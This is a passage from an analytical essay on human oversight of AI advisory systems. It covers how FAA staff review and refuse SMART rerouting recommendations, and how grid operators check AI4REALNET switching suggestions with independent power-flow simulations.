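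The Atlanta figures are good evidence that facilities have the authority to refuse recommendations, since they turned down eight, or 14 per cent. The figures don't show whether those eight were bad or whether anyone checked the other 50 carefully. Authority also depends on whether people are willing to use it. The November letter cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the speed of the rollout. Nobody has established that this happened, but staff who believed it might hesitate to refuse. The incentives already favour acceptance, since a refused reroute loses minutes that an airline can count, while accepting a bad one may only add to a controller's workload.

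It is also unclear whether a controller can refuse a reroute that local managers have accepted. Saying "the human decides" is too vague without naming which human, because with SMART it is mostly a traffic manager or a facility manager, and the controller receives the result.

Having several reviewers may help less than it appears to. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four fields, including air traffic control, and in their hiring example found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. SMART's recommendations pass through at least three FAA offices. If each office independently caught half of the bad ones, together they would catch 87.5 per cent, but they would catch only 50 per cent if the second and third left the checking to the first.

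SMART therefore gives people a real right to refuse its recommendations and, on most days, enough time to do so. It is much less certain that they have enough information to refuse the right ones. SMART also complicates the idea that AI frees people for strategic work, because traffic managers were already doing strategic work and SMART now drafts some of their plans. If they mainly review those drafts, their role will have shifted from planning toward monitoring.

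### The power grid

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, is developing AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic, and testing them in simulation. The assistant for power grids recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines, and the operator decides what to do.

Grid operators must keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single component, a rule much like NATS's fail-safe method. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 100 megawatts each and are each carrying 60. Both are within their limits, but if one fails, the other will have to carry 120. The operator therefore acts before any failure, either by asking power stations to change their output or by switching connections at substations to change how the power flows.

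Switching costs little, but there are too many combinations for a person to search. Ten substations with four possible arrangements each can be set up in more than a million ways. The number of combinations makes an AI assistant attractive, but it also prevents the operator from comparing the assistant's suggestion with all the alternatives.

A grid operator can check the AI's suggestions more easily than a traffic manager can, because the physics of power flow is well understood. An ordinary simulation, independent of the AI, can show within seconds whether the suggested arrangement overloads a line and whether it would still hold if another component failed. The operator can then refuse a bad suggestion on those grounds, even without understanding how the AI arrived at it.

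In other respects the grid leaves less room for error, because a remotely operated switch opens on command, whereas a pilot can object to a clearance. The AI Act also treats the two fields differently, since Article 14 will apply directly to AI safety components in electricity supply from December 2027. But an assistant that only gives advice may not count as a safety component.

The grid operator's advantage also shrinks when plans are made further ahead. A simulation can show that an arrangement is safe for the expected demand and wind power, but if the wind forecast is wrong, the check will be wrong too. For a plan made six hours ahead, the grid operator depends on a forecast almost as much as the traffic manager does.
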